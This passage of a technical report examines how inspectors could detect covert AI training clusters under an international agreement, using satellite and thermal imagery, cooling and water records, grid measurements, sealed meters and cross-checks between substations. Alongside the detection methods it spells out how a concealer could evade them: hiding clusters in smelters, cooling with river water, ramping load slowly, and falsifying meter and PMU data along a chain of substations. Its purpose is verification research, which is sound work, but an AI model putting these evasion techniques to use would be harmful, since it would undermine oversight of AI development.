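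Hiding a cluster inside a large industrial building removes much of this contrast. In the corner of a smelter's potline hall, for example, a 10 MW cluster no longer looks like a small building with too much cooling. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be hard to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings in satellite images, though they suggest cooling may be the main difference.

### Checking claims in Ajman and Memphis

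The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what images can add at two sites whose locations were already public.

In October 2024, the company Khazna said it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and a satellite image from the previous day confirmed this. Khazna expected the site to be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025, it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed that the foundations were unfinished. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". The steel framework was only nearing completion in August. By then, Khazna had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fitted the images much better.

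At xAI's Memphis site, the aerial photographs described in the previous section had already contradicted the stated number of gas turbines. FAS adds a satellite image from October 2025 that shows 12 turbines, within the permit's limit of 15.

FAS also used the images to estimate the site's power supply. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation, and a newer one was about the same size, so FAS inferred another 150 MW. The total matched the utility's plan to supply 300 MW. Epoch AI's cooling-based estimates for the site ranged from 200 to 500 MW. Substation size may give a better estimate than cooling equipment when a similar substation nearby has a known capacity.

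FAS concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site or finding an unknown one. Construction changes large areas of ground and sometimes exposes the layout of the halls before the roof goes on. An inspector who suspects that a smelter site contains a cluster should therefore obtain old images as well as new ones. Free Sentinel-2 images, with pixels 10 metres across, can show cleared land and new roofs. Identifying equipment requires pixels of 50 centimetres or less, and counting a chiller's fans requires pixels of about 30 centimetres.

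### Computing heat beside furnace heat

The 800 MW smelter from the earlier example gives off about half its power, or 400 MW, as heat, ignoring the smaller loads on the site. Most of the rest stays in the metal as chemical energy. Adding a 150 MW cluster raises the heat to 550 MW. If the cluster replaces 150 MW of smelting, the heat still rises, to 475 MW. An observer who could measure the whole site's heat could therefore detect the cluster in either case. Nobody can do this accurately from orbit, because wind carries most of the heat away in warm air.

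A thermal satellite records infrared radiation from surfaces, and most of it comes from the hot ones. The molten bath in an aluminium cell is at 950 °C and molten steel is hotter still, while the water leaving a cluster might be at 40 °C. In surroundings at 15 °C, a square metre of metal at 300 °C exceeds the background infrared by nearly 40 times as much as a square metre at 40 °C does. At a wavelength of 4 micrometres, in the mid-wave band, the ratio is about 300. An exposed duct or a ladle of steel could easily appear brighter than a chiller next to it.

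Most of a smelter's hottest surfaces are indoors, however, so the satellite mainly detects warm roofs and vents. It can distinguish a cluster from a smelter only if its pixels are small enough to separate neighbouring buildings. Landsat 8, a government satellite, has a thermal resolution of 100 metres, according to Teague and colleagues, so one pixel covers 10,000 square metres, about the area a 50 MW cluster needs. If 2,000 square metres of chillers were 10 °C warmer than their surroundings, they would raise the pixel's average temperature by only 2 °C, and a dark roof warmed by the sun could do the same.

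The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2 in March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. At that resolution, the 50 MW cluster covers about 800 pixels, and individual groups of chillers should be visible. HotSat-2 works in the mid-wave infrared band, where furnaces outshine cooler equipment the most. Clouds block its view too, so an inspector might need several attempts to get a usable image.

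SatVu has published a thermal image, at 3.5-metre resolution, of a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that shows heat from the mine's cooling systems and substations. The company says the image also distinguishes working parts of the site from dormant ones, according to DataCentreNews UK. SatVu sells these images, and the mine is not concealed. Still, detecting a warm electrical yard beside a supposedly closed building is easier than estimating how many megawatts the site uses.

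Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre's temperature may stay within a narrow range all day because its chips run continuously. A smelter's does too, so a steady temperature would not reveal a cluster there. At a steelworks, however, the furnace, rolling mill and casting line all cool during a maintenance stoppage, while a cluster's chillers stay warm. The best time for a thermal image is therefore a winter night during a stoppage, when sunlight can't have warmed the roofs. A retired potline allows a similar check, because its hall should be cold.

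### Can the host's own cooling carry the load?

A concealer would prefer to use existing cooling equipment, but a smelter has little of it. The heat from its cells mostly leaves through the hall's roof vents and the exhaust ducts, and operators keep water away from molten aluminium because the two can explode. The casting shop does use water, but cooling 500,000 tonnes of metal a year from its molten state releases an average of only about 17 MW. Even if the shop's cooling system were twice as large as necessary, the spare 17 MW would cool only about a third of a 50 MW cluster.

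A steelworks uses more water for its size, but it is smaller. Casting 100 tonnes of steel an hour releases roughly 20 MW of heat in the casting machine as the steel solidifies and cools, and the furnace's water-cooled walls add some more. A 50 MW cluster would produce more heat than the works' cooling system could remove. The cluster would also need cooling while the works was shut, so vapour could rise from the cooling towers when nobody would expect it.

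The captive coal plant described in the previous section offers much more cooling capacity. A 400 MW unit at 36% efficiency loses about 700 MW as heat, perhaps 500 MW of it through the cooling system. If one of the smelter's three units is shut down, that unit's cooling tower could easily cool a 150 MW cluster. The operator would have to run the cluster on grid power or cut aluminium production, because otherwise the third unit would be needed to power the cluster. Vapour over the cooling tower while the unit's stack was cold would be strong evidence of another heat source.

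The concealer could also cool the cluster by moving air through a potline hall, which already has large vents. Smelting that draws 150 MW releases about 75 MW of heat, and removing it with air that warms by 25 °C takes 2,500 cubic metres a second. A cluster drawing the same power would need 8,300 cubic metres a second, because computers can't tolerate air as hot as a smelter can. The concealer would therefore have to add fans or widen the openings, filter out the smelter's corrosive dust, and slow the chips down on hot days. The hall might still look like an ordinary working potline from above, so an inspector would have to rely on alumina deliveries and metal shipments instead.

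Someone who can't reuse existing equipment has to buy more. Baker and colleagues recommend checking data-centre suppliers' public statements and private records for signs of hidden sites. An aluminium smelter would find it hard to justify an order for 110 large chillers. A state could buy them through other companies or make them itself, so a supplier's records are better evidence against a firm than against a state.

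### River water and water bills

River water needs neither towers nor chillers outdoors, which makes it attractive at a works that already has a large intake. The warming, once the discharge has mixed with the river, is:

*Temperature rise in °C = megawatts of heat ÷ (4.2 × river flow in cubic metres per second)*

A 150 MW cluster would warm a river flowing at 20 cubic metres a second by 1.8 °C. In a river flowing at 500 cubic metres a second, the rise would be 0.07 °C, far too small to notice among ordinary changes in the river's temperature.

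The warm discharge is easiest to detect at the outlet, before it mixes with the river. A flow of 3.6 cubic metres a second at 10 °C above the river's temperature would show clearly on a thermometer there, and probably on a high-resolution thermal camera. But the operator could first dilute it with extra river water. If the steelworks already discharges warm water, the inspector also needs to know how much heat that water should contain. Two thermometers and a flow meter on the site's intake and outlet would directly measure the heat added to the water, and readings taken during a stoppage would again be the easiest to interpret.

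A cluster with cooling towers shows up in water supply records. A 50 MW cluster would evaporate about 160,000 tonnes of water over a 90-day run. Towers also have to drain off some water to stop salts building up, so a site that evaporates 5,300 tonnes a day might need a supply of 7,000 tonnes. Inspectors could compare the site's water use with its output, much as they do with electricity. A smelter needs little water, so the extra use would stand out. An operator could avoid a utility's records by pumping from a river or a private well, or could use air-cooled chillers, which need almost no water.

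### Transformers, trenches and noise

A smelter converted to computing also needs different electrical equipment. A line of 450 aluminium cells in series runs on direct current at about 2,000 volts, which ordinary servers can't use. If each transformer for the computing halls supplies 2.5 MW, a 150 MW cluster needs about 60 of them. Each is roughly the size of a small van, and they often stand in rows outside the building.

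Power also has to reach them from the main substation. At 33,000 volts, 150 MW requires a current of about 2,600 amperes. If one buried circuit carries 500 amperes, the operator needs five or six circuits. The trench will leave a visible strip of disturbed ground until grass or paving covers it. If the main substation has spare capacity, this work inside the site may be the only electrical construction. If the cluster's load is added to that of a plant at full production, the site may also need a new high-voltage transformer, which can weigh more than 100 tonnes and travels on a special road or rail vehicle.

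All of this could be put indoors or underground. FAS points out that builders in hot countries may put substations indoors, and cables to the data hall can run underground. Epoch AI says that Chinese substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, though the cables leading out of them remain visible. A roofed substation in China should therefore not count as a sign of concealment.

Epoch AI also recognises data centres by their rows of diesel backup generators. A lack of generators doesn't rule out a hidden training cluster, which could do without most of them. A power cut would stop the run, but the operator could restart it from the last saved copy of the model and lose perhaps a few hours of work.

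Fans and transformers make a constant noise. If each of 110 chillers has a sound power of 100 decibels, they would produce about 52 decibels at a distance of 1 km, ignoring absorption by the air and shielding by buildings. That is about as loud as a quiet conversation and would be noticeable in the countryside at night. Next to a steelworks that already produces 60 decibels at the same spot, the chillers would raise the level by less than 1 decibel, a change nobody would hear. A microphone would pick them up more easily while the steelworks is stopped. Transformers hum at twice the mains frequency, 100 or 120 hertz, but so do the steelworks' own transformers.

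### Heat and sound under the sea

The ocean is a much larger heat sink than a river, and a data centre on the seabed has no roof or chillers to photograph. In a September 2026 study, Teague and colleagues considered a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that would draw 150 to 200 MW. They assumed 2 MW per sealed pod, more than anyone has verifiably run underwater, so the cluster would need 75 to 100 pods spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

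They calculated how fast the current must be to hide the heat, using the river calculation with the flow equal to the current's speed multiplied by the width of the cluster and the depth of water in which the heat mixes. Seawater near the surface naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 °C, even in calmer ocean regions, so they took 0.3 °C as the largest rise that would go unnoticed. For 200 MW of heat, a cluster 100 metres wide and a mixing depth of 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres a second is enough, and coastal currents are usually much faster.

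Waste heat warms calm water more than moving water. In a lake or sheltered inlet where water moves at only 0.005 metres a second, 150 MW of heat would raise the surface temperature by 0.68 °C if it mixed through 35 metres of water. In summer, when warm water floats on cold and the heat stays in the top 10 metres, the rise would be about 2.4 °C. Someone hiding a cluster would therefore avoid quiet coves, which might otherwise seem the safest places to build.

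Satellites have tracked warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant for up to 100 km. That plant generates about 5,900 MW of electricity and releases roughly twice as much heat, all from one point at the surface. The underwater cluster would be harder to detect because it would release less than 2% as much heat, spread out and at depth. HotSat-2's sharper images don't solve this problem, because the satellite does not record the two longer wavelengths needed to measure the sea's absolute temperature.

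Sound is only slightly more promising. Teague and colleagues started with the hum of ordinary transformers, converted it to underwater units, allowed for losses through the hull and added up the noise from all the pods. They estimated a source level of 127 to 147 underwater decibels at 1 metre, which isn't comparable with decibels in air. Allowing for background noise and losses in shallow water, they judged that a floating microphone would need to be within about 5 to 20 km to detect the pods. A microphone that close would usually be inside the host state's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast.

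Inspectors who heard the hum also wouldn't know its source, because ships' generators, pumping stations and wind farms produce sound at the same frequencies. A single offshore wind turbine, at about 156 decibels, may be louder than the whole cluster. To confirm what was there, inspectors would probably have to send an underwater vehicle with sonar. The host could detect it, so the agreement would need to permit its use.

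Construction is easier to detect. The pods are large pressure vessels, and building them takes skills similar to those for building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps only 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables that a large cluster would need. Satellites can monitor the shipyards, and radar images can find ships that have switched off their tracking transponders. A cable laid before the agreement began could escape notice, but large training runs need constant repairs, so ships would probably keep returning to the site.

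Teague and colleagues conclude that an ordinary-looking industrial building is much easier to build secretly than an underwater site, because the equipment arrives in normal shipments and nobody is surprised to see workers there. They think the building may be easier to detect once it is running, though they did not calculate the heat or noise of a building on land. This seems right for a building with its own chillers or cooling towers, but a cluster that releases its heat into a large river or through a potline hall's vents might be about as hard to recognise from outside as one on the seabed.

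## Using grid operators' data to verify an agreement

A cluster that shows few outward signs still changes the current in the lines that supply it, unless it generates its own power. Grid operators already measure many of those lines, some of them dozens of times a second, to keep supply and demand balanced. Inspectors could use the same records. But operators chose their instruments to prevent blackouts, and if a government is hiding a cluster, the operators in that country may answer to it.

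### What operators record

Control-room staff monitor the grid through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which usually collects a reading every one to five seconds. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) describes two faster kinds of instrument. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) samples voltage and current thousands of times a second and condenses the samples into 30, 60 or 120 time-stamped reports a second. A digital fault recorder stores the waveform itself, but usually only when a short circuit or other disturbance triggers it.

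| Record | Usual rate | Cluster starting or stopping | Iteration cadence | Flicker at 5 to 30 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCADA | One reading every 1 to 5 seconds | Yes | No | No |
| PMU | 30 to 120 reports a second | Yes | Yes | Unreliable |
| Fault recorder | Thousands of samples a second | Only if triggered | Only if it records continuously | Yes |

SCADA readings can't show the cadence of training because whole training cycles pass between them. A PMU takes well over the ten readings a second recommended earlier for the training tracker, and Chatterjee and colleagues consider PMUs reliable for measuring oscillations between 0.1 and 2 Hz.

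Phasor measurement units (PMUs) measure faster oscillations less accurately. In October 2024, a PMU reporting 30 times a second at a large Texas cryptocurrency mine showed a 25 MW oscillation at about 7.5 Hz. A fault recorder at the same place showed that the oscillation was actually 50 MW at about 23 Hz. The PMU's filter had weakened the signal, and its reporting rate had made the frequency appear lower, because at 30 reports a second an oscillation at 22.5 Hz gives the same readings as one at 7.5 Hz.

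Recording the waveform continuously would avoid both errors but produce about 20 times as much data as PMU reports. Three voltages and three currents, sampled 4,800 times a second at two bytes per sample, come to about 5 gigabytes a day for one supply.

### Tracing a rhythm to one building

In July 2025, engineers at the Virginia utility Dominion Energy saw the load on a 230 kV line swinging by 10 to 15 MW after another line went out of service. The swings looked like a sign that the grid was becoming unstable. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior and the Need for Long* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) uses data from phasor measurement units (PMUs) to find the real cause.

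To find the source of power swings on a transmission line, investigators first calculated the spectrum of the line's power, which had peaks at 0.4 Hz and its multiples. They then compared how strongly each nearby line and load fluctuated at those frequencies. One of the two supplies to a 100 MW data centre stood out, while the other was quiet because the data centre had temporarily moved its load off it. By comparing the timing of voltage and power changes, the investigators confirmed that the data centre's load was driving the swings and not responding to them. A full day of records showed the same rhythm before an outage forced more of the power onto one line, so the outage had not caused the swings.

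The swings faded quickly with distance. At the next large substation they divided among several lines and transformers, and the generators at the nearest power station showed no relevant response. An inspector would therefore need data from the site's own substation or one close to it.

The rhythm's frequency also changed over time. It was most often 0.2 Hz, but it was 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and 0.4 Hz almost a year later. Kimpson and colleagues' tracker covers 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, so it could detect a 0.2 Hz rhythm only through multiples of that frequency. Mishra and colleagues do not say what the computers were doing, so the case shows how to find the source of a rhythm but not how to recognise training.

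Operators may also make the rhythm fainter by limiting swings in data-centre load. Chatterjee and colleagues list several proposed limits. American Transmission Company, a Midwestern operator, would allow 25 MW from peak to trough, while ERCOT would forbid repeated changes of more than 10 MW within five seconds. A 50 MW cluster that dips by 15 MW in each cycle would meet American Transmission Company's limit but break ERCOT's. Alberta's operator proposes a much stricter limit of 16 kW per 100 milliseconds, which would let the load change by only 80 kW in half a second, or about 0.5% of that dip.

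A declared cluster would need batteries or other smoothing equipment to meet limits like Alberta's. Enforcing the limits would at least give the grid operator a reason to install fast instruments at every large data centre.

### Distorted waves and sudden drops

Electronic equipment can also cause oscillations on the grid. Dominion recorded oscillations of 14.7 to 14.8 Hz from a data centre. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute oscillations at conventional data centres mainly to power converters and their controls, so a fast oscillation is poor evidence of AI training.

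Power supplies also create harmonics, which are currents at multiples of the mains frequency that distort the voltage wave. In December 2024, Bloomberg published an analysis of readings from Ting sensors plugged into home outlets. More than three-quarters of the highly distorted readings came from within 50 miles of significant data-centre activity. The Chicago utility ComEd disputed the analysis, and data centres tend to be near cities, which have many other sources of distortion. A smelter's rectifiers also produce strong harmonics.

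The largest disturbance happened in northern Virginia on 22 July 2026. A wire came loose on a 230 kV line and caused a short circuit. Each time the fault occurred, protective equipment cut it off within two to three mains cycles, or at most a twentieth of a second. But the voltage had dipped, and data centres switched to backup power to protect their computers. Dominion put this first loss of load at 2,970 MW. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which made data centres drawing another 1,099 MW disconnect.

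PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, called it the largest such event in its history. Two earlier events, in July 2024 and February 2025, each removed about 1,500 MW.

The operators' figures for the July 22 event differ slightly. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that PJM's total load fell by 3,779 MW and reached its low point at 7:56:45. Dominion's timeline puts the second loss almost a minute after that. The two losses Dominion lists add up to 4,069 MW, but its comparison of load before and after the event gives 3,869 MW. Dominion calls its findings preliminary, and nobody had a motive to falsify these totals. Inspectors should expect similar mismatches between honest records, and should check whether the clocks agree before accusing anyone of falsifying data.

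A voltage dip could also expose a hidden cluster. If a short circuit near the 800 MW smelter made the cluster's backup batteries take over, a PMU on the smelter's supply would record a sudden 50 MW drop in load. The cluster's operator couldn't solve this by removing the batteries, because a deep enough dip would then crash the servers. If the load fell by the same amount after each of several dips, that would be a good reason to ask what had disconnected.

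A sudden loss of load would not prove that the load was computing. Most of the sudden losses since 2023 that ERCOT lists in conference slides published by NERC (2026) involved cryptocurrency mines, but three involved a single industrial site with variable-speed motor drives, and another included oil and gas sites. Some of a smelter's own equipment could disconnect in the same way.

### The alert of May 2026

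The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid. On 4 May 2026 it issued its highest-level alert, Level 3, about data centres, cryptocurrency mines and other "computational loads". NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to large customers cutting their load, or making it oscillate, within seconds, which left operators little time to react. According to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, an earlier survey found that grid models could not predict how 77% of the data-centre load it covered would behave in a disturbance.

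The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions. In the sixth, NERC asks the companies that own transmission lines to install fault recorders at computational loads or get access to the customer's recorders. The recorders should run continuously at lower resolution and switch to higher resolution when triggered. NERC leaves the sampling rates to be set for each site. If the continuous record had ten readings a second, an inspector could use it to look for the cadence.

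Several of the other actions would also help an inspector. Grid planners should:

- collect each site's expected minimum and maximum load, its on-site generation and how fast its load can change
- ask whether the site will be used for AI training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary computing, and in what proportions
- model computing separately from other industrial load
- review the site again if its owner converts it to a significantly different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.

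Transmission owners should also test new sites at full load and no load where possible, which would give inspectors a baseline. The remaining actions cover grid studies, protection settings and communication between control rooms and data centres.

The companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC can't penalise them for ignoring the recommended actions. The alert also covers only computing that the grid company has been told about, so a smelter with a secret cluster would not get a fault recorder under it.

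NERC's definition of a computational load has become less useful for finding hidden clusters. When NERC issued the alert, its draft registration rule covered any load of at least 20 MW, connected at 60 kV, that contained more than 1 MW of computing equipment. On a plain reading, the 800 MW smelter with a 50 MW cluster would have had to register. By August, according to Wharton, the draft covered only sites that "primarily" contain computing equipment, draw at least 50 MW and connect at 100 kV or more. Under that version, neither the smelter as a whole nor a separate 49 MW computing hall would qualify. An AI agreement should use wording closer to the earlier draft.

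In July, the federal energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards by the end of 2026. PJM (2026) announced its own proposed connection requirements in September, and *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that both organisations submitted proposals to FERC in November. FERC had already approved a PJM registry of loads of 50 MW or more, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. The registry will list each site's location and planned growth in load, again as declared by the companies.

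### How far 150 MW moves the frequency

A sudden change in load also shifts the frequency of the whole grid, though this effect is much fainter. Most large generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, normally 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in China. If a large load disconnects, the generators briefly produce more power than customers use, and the surplus makes them speed up. Within seconds, automatic controls stop the rise in frequency by reducing the flow of steam, gas or water to the turbines. The operator then adjusts generation over the following minutes to bring the frequency back to normal.

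Engineers describe a grid's stiffness by its frequency response, the number of megawatts that shift its frequency by 0.1 Hz:

*Shift in Hz = 0.1 × change in MW ÷ frequency response in MW per 0.1 Hz*

NERC has set the minimum frequency response for the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronised grid covering most of eastern North America, at roughly 1,000 MW per 0.1 Hz. At that figure, a 150 MW cluster that switched off suddenly would raise the frequency by 0.015 Hz (15 mHz).

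The real grid is stiffer. In the July event, the loss of about 3,800 MW of load raised the frequency to 60.092 Hz. If the frequency started at exactly 60 Hz, the response was about 4,100 MW per 0.1 Hz, and 150 MW would shift the frequency by 3.7 mHz. If only the first 2,970 MW had disconnected by the time of the peak, the shift would be 4.6 mHz.

| Sudden change in load | Shift at NERC's minimum response | Shift at 4,100 MW per 0.1 Hz |
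|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 1 mHz | 0.2 mHz |
| 50 MW | 5 mHz | 1.2 mHz |
| 150 MW | 15 mHz | 3.7 mHz |

Sensors plugged into ordinary outlets can measure frequency shifts this small. The FNET network, run by the University of Tennessee and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, uses such sensors to record frequency ten times a second with an error of about 0.5 mHz. The shift from the 150 MW change would be about seven times that error.

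Distinguishing the change from everything else on the grid is harder. Frequency commonly wanders by 10 mHz or more as customers and power plants change their use and output, and many legitimate loads and generators switch 150 MW at once. The reading also gives little information about where the change happened. *Three Points on One Interconnection*, a hobbyist's account of the July event by kilovar1959, shows the same rise on home monitors in Virginia and Ohio. Analysts can estimate the location of a very large event from the slightly different times at which the change reaches each sensor, but a 4 mHz shift would usually be too faint for this.

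Voltage indicates location better than frequency does. Ting Labs, which sells the home sensors mentioned earlier, says its network of 1.4 million sensors recorded the July frequency rise across the whole interconnection, while the large voltage swings were mostly in northern Virginia and Maryland. A 150 MW cluster would affect voltage much less, so sensors would have to be close to it to detect the change.

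A cluster's operator can avoid even the brief frequency shift by starting the cluster slowly. Adding 150 MW over an hour raises the load by 2.5 MW a minute, which the grid's controls can correct for as it happens. Once the cluster is running steadily, generation matches the new load and the frequency is back to normal, so frequency measurements no longer show the cluster's presence.

The power swings of the training cycle are also hard to detect in the grid's frequency, because heavy generators can't change speed much within a second. If the rotating machines on the grid store 2 million megawatt-seconds of energy, a 45 MW swing once a second would move the frequency by less than 0.2 mHz. Averaging many cycles might reveal a change that small if the cycles were perfectly regular, but their timing drifts.

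The cluster's operator has less control over sudden stops. Meta's Llama 3 run had about eight unexpected interruptions a day, and each one might cut the chips' power draw in a 150 MW cluster by more than 100 MW. Each stop would look like many other events in the grid's frequency record, but a phasor measurement unit (PMU) at the cluster's own substation would show it clearly, so negotiators would do better to seek this local data.

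### Sealed meters owned by the inspectors

For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has collected data from places it doesn't control. It installs cameras, radiation detectors and electronic seals in nuclear facilities, and much of this equipment can send data to the agency with no inspector present. Tamper-evident housings protect the instruments. Each instrument also uses a secret key to calculate a code, called a digital signature, from each block of data. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether somebody has altered the data.

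An AI agreement could put similar protection around an electricity meter. The host could not change a signed reading unnoticed, but it could keep the meter from measuring all the power the site uses. For example, it could route part of the current around the instrument transformer that scales it down for the meter, or build another line that bypasses the meter. Inspectors would have to seal the instrument transformers and their wiring too, and check for new lines.

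The host also has reason to distrust the meter, which might contain a hidden radio or record more than agreed. One solution is for the inspectorate to bring several identical meters and let the host choose which to install and which to take apart.

Even if the meters were accurate, sharing their readings would reveal commercial and military secrets. A competitor who knew a smelter's daily electricity use could estimate its output to within a few per cent. Readings taken every minute would show each melt at a steelworks, and might show unusual activity at a military base before an operation. Frequent readings from an AI campus could reveal when a company started a training run and how often the run failed.

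The meter can reveal less by analysing the fast readings itself and sending out only the daily energy use and a score for how closely the power use matches the rhythms of AI training. Chatterjee and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement for monitoring oscillations, mainly because it reduces the data that must be transmitted. The detailed recording could stay on site, sealed by both sides, in case of a dispute.

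But the host can withhold data stored on site. In February 2021, Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to recordings from some of its monitoring equipment, though the cameras kept running. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 cameras, and the agency could no longer maintain a continuous record of some nuclear activities. An AI agreement should therefore require the host to send at least the summaries out of the country continuously, and should specify how long a gap may last before the host has to admit inspectors.

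### An authenticated stream from the operator

Inspectors could instead receive data from instruments that the grid operator already runs. The data would cover far more substations than inspectors could equip with their own instruments, including some near sites that nobody suspects yet.

The digital signature on each reading has to come from the instrument at the substation. If the operator's central computer adds it, the operator can sign invented readings as easily as real ones. A state that owns the operator could still fake readings signed at the substation, by having engineers copy the secret key or feed the instrument an artificial signal. To do the same, a firm would first have to bribe or hack its way into the operator's equipment.

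The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a precedent for letting the host country run the instruments. Although the treaty has not entered into force, countries host stations that monitor for nuclear explosions and send digitally signed data to an international centre. All signatories can get the data, and seismologists elsewhere can compare it with their own measurements.

Grid data is more sensitive than earthquake data. A full stream of it would show which lines carry the most power and which substations an attacker would have to destroy to black out a city or a base. It would also show the load of every large customer connected directly to the transmission grid. Even within the United States, NERC promises to protect the confidential and critical infrastructure information it collects through its alert, and gives FERC only an anonymised report. China and the United States are therefore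 unlikely to share full, live grid data with each other.

As a compromise, the operator could keep the data but send inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of it every hour. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing useful about the readings, but any later change to them would produce a different code. Inspectors could then request the records for a few substations and dates, and use the fingerprints to check that the operator had not altered them. A government that wanted to cheat would have to falsify the data as it came in, before knowing which records inspectors would request.

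### Independent sensors in ordinary outlets

Outlet sensors need the least cooperation from the host country, because a foreign embassy could run one if it draws power from the same synchronised grid as the suspected site. The host could seize sensors outside the embassy, jam sensors' satellite clocks or supply a building with artificially altered power. But frequency is nearly the same across the whole grid, so readings from a sensor on altered power would differ from the others. The sensors' owners could also invent readings, which is a reason for several countries to run their own sensors.

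A few frequency sensors would reveal almost no confidential information, since anyone connected to the grid can make the same measurement. A dense network that recorded voltage would be more intrusive and might reveal when a nearby factory or military site switches on large equipment.

These sensors can help authenticate other data, though they can't find a steady 150 MW cluster. The grid's small frequency changes form a pattern that does not repeat, and forensic analysts use traces of it in the background hum of audio to check when a recording was made. If a host replayed last month's PMU data from a substation as today's, the frequency pattern in that data would not match the outlet sensors' readings. The check would not catch a host that kept the true frequency and altered only the current.

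### Comparing neighbouring substations

To catch a falsified current reading, inspectors can compare the power recorded at both ends of each line. Suppose two lines supply the 800 MW smelter and a hidden 50 MW cluster. Each line delivers 425 MW and loses 4 MW. Officials subtract the cluster's power from the smelter's record, which now shows 800 MW arriving. The records from the two substations at the other end still show 858 MW leaving. Line losses account for 8 MW of the difference, leaving 50 MW unexplained.

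If each measurement has an error of 0.6% and the loss estimate could be off by a fifth, the combined uncertainty is about 6 MW. A falsification of 19 MW or more would be noticeable, but a 10 MW cluster could go undetected.

The officials would therefore also have to reduce the readings at both neighbouring substations. Those substations would then appear to receive more power than they sent out, so the officials would have to alter the next ones. They could stop at a place where 50 MW is hard to check, such as a city whose consumption they could overstate by that amount. They would also have to remove the training cycle and every sudden stop from each fast record that shows them.

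PMUs allow one more check, because they record the timing of the voltage wave as well as its size. Power flows along a line when the wave at the receiving end lags slightly behind the wave at the sending end. Engineers express the lag as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle:

*Megawatts = kilovolts² × sine of the angle ÷ reactance in ohms*

On a 330 kV line with a reactance (opposition to alternating current) of 16 ohms, 425 MW produces an angle of 3.58 degrees and 400 MW produces 3.37 degrees. If officials altered only the current readings, this 0.21-degree difference would remain in the data. For the 150 MW cluster, the difference would be 0.63 degrees.

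The angles are so small that measurement error could make a single comparison miss the 50 MW cluster and perhaps the larger one. The standard limit on a PMU's total error is 1% under steady conditions, according to meeting notes from NASPI (2026), a group of engineers who work with PMUs. That limit allows an angle error of up to 0.57 degrees at each end of the line. Comparing the angle with its own past values should work better, as it does for a revenue meter.

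A government with a good computer model of its grid could calculate false currents, voltages and angles that all agree. However, it would have to do this for every substation in the chain, and one accurate meter between the smelter and the place where the false readings end would contradict the rest. Inspectors could therefore keep a few portable sealed meters and move them at short notice to substations they choose.

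## What the search for secret uranium enrichment shows about electricity as evidence

Sealed meters need the host's consent, but American intelligence analysts once estimated the electrical load of a secret Soviet plant without any meters. The plant enriched uranium, a process that then used so much power that electricity seemed a good way to detect and measure it. Later attempts were less successful. These cases, along with cryptocurrency mining, are the closest thing to practical experience for an analyst looking for a training cluster.

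### Why enrichment needed so much power

Natural uranium is a mix of isotopes, which are forms of an element that differ in atomic weight. Uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb, makes up 0.7%, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Bomb makers usually want about 90% uranium-235. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight.

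A gaseous diffusion plant pumps uranium hexafluoride gas against a porous barrier. Molecules with uranium-235 are lighter and move slightly faster, so slightly more get through. One stage can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%. Reaching 90% uranium-235 means raising that ratio about 1,260-fold, which takes nearly 1,700 stages even with perfect barriers. The gas loses pressure at every barrier, so each stage needs a compressor, and the plant must also remove the heat from compression.

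By 1945, the American diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to a passage from Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). To make *P* kilograms of product from *F* kilograms of feed, leaving *W* kilograms of waste:

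*SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))*

Here *p*, *w* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. If the waste still contains 0.3%, one kilogram of 90% uranium takes 218 kg of natural uranium and 193 SWU. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year can therefore make about 26 kg a year, roughly enough for one simple bomb. Its average load is:

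*Megawatts = SWU per year × kilowatt-hours per SWU ÷ 8,760,000*

An efficient diffusion plant typically uses about 2,400 kWh per SWU, so producing 5,000 SWU a year takes 1.4 MW, only as much as 1,000 H100s draw. Diffusion plants were conspicuous mainly because the great powers wanted material for hundreds of bombs a year.

### Reading the Urals grid from a magazine photograph

In August 1958, Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled power flows for the Boston Edison utility, showed his colleague Lowenhaupt a picture from the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. The picture was of the control room of the Urals power system in Sverdlovsk, with a wall diagram of the region's power stations, transmission lines and substations. A censor had taped over the names and meters. Lowenhaupt recalls in *The Decryption of a Picture* that Reeves thought decoding the diagram was hopeless, and that he badgered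 Reeves into trying.
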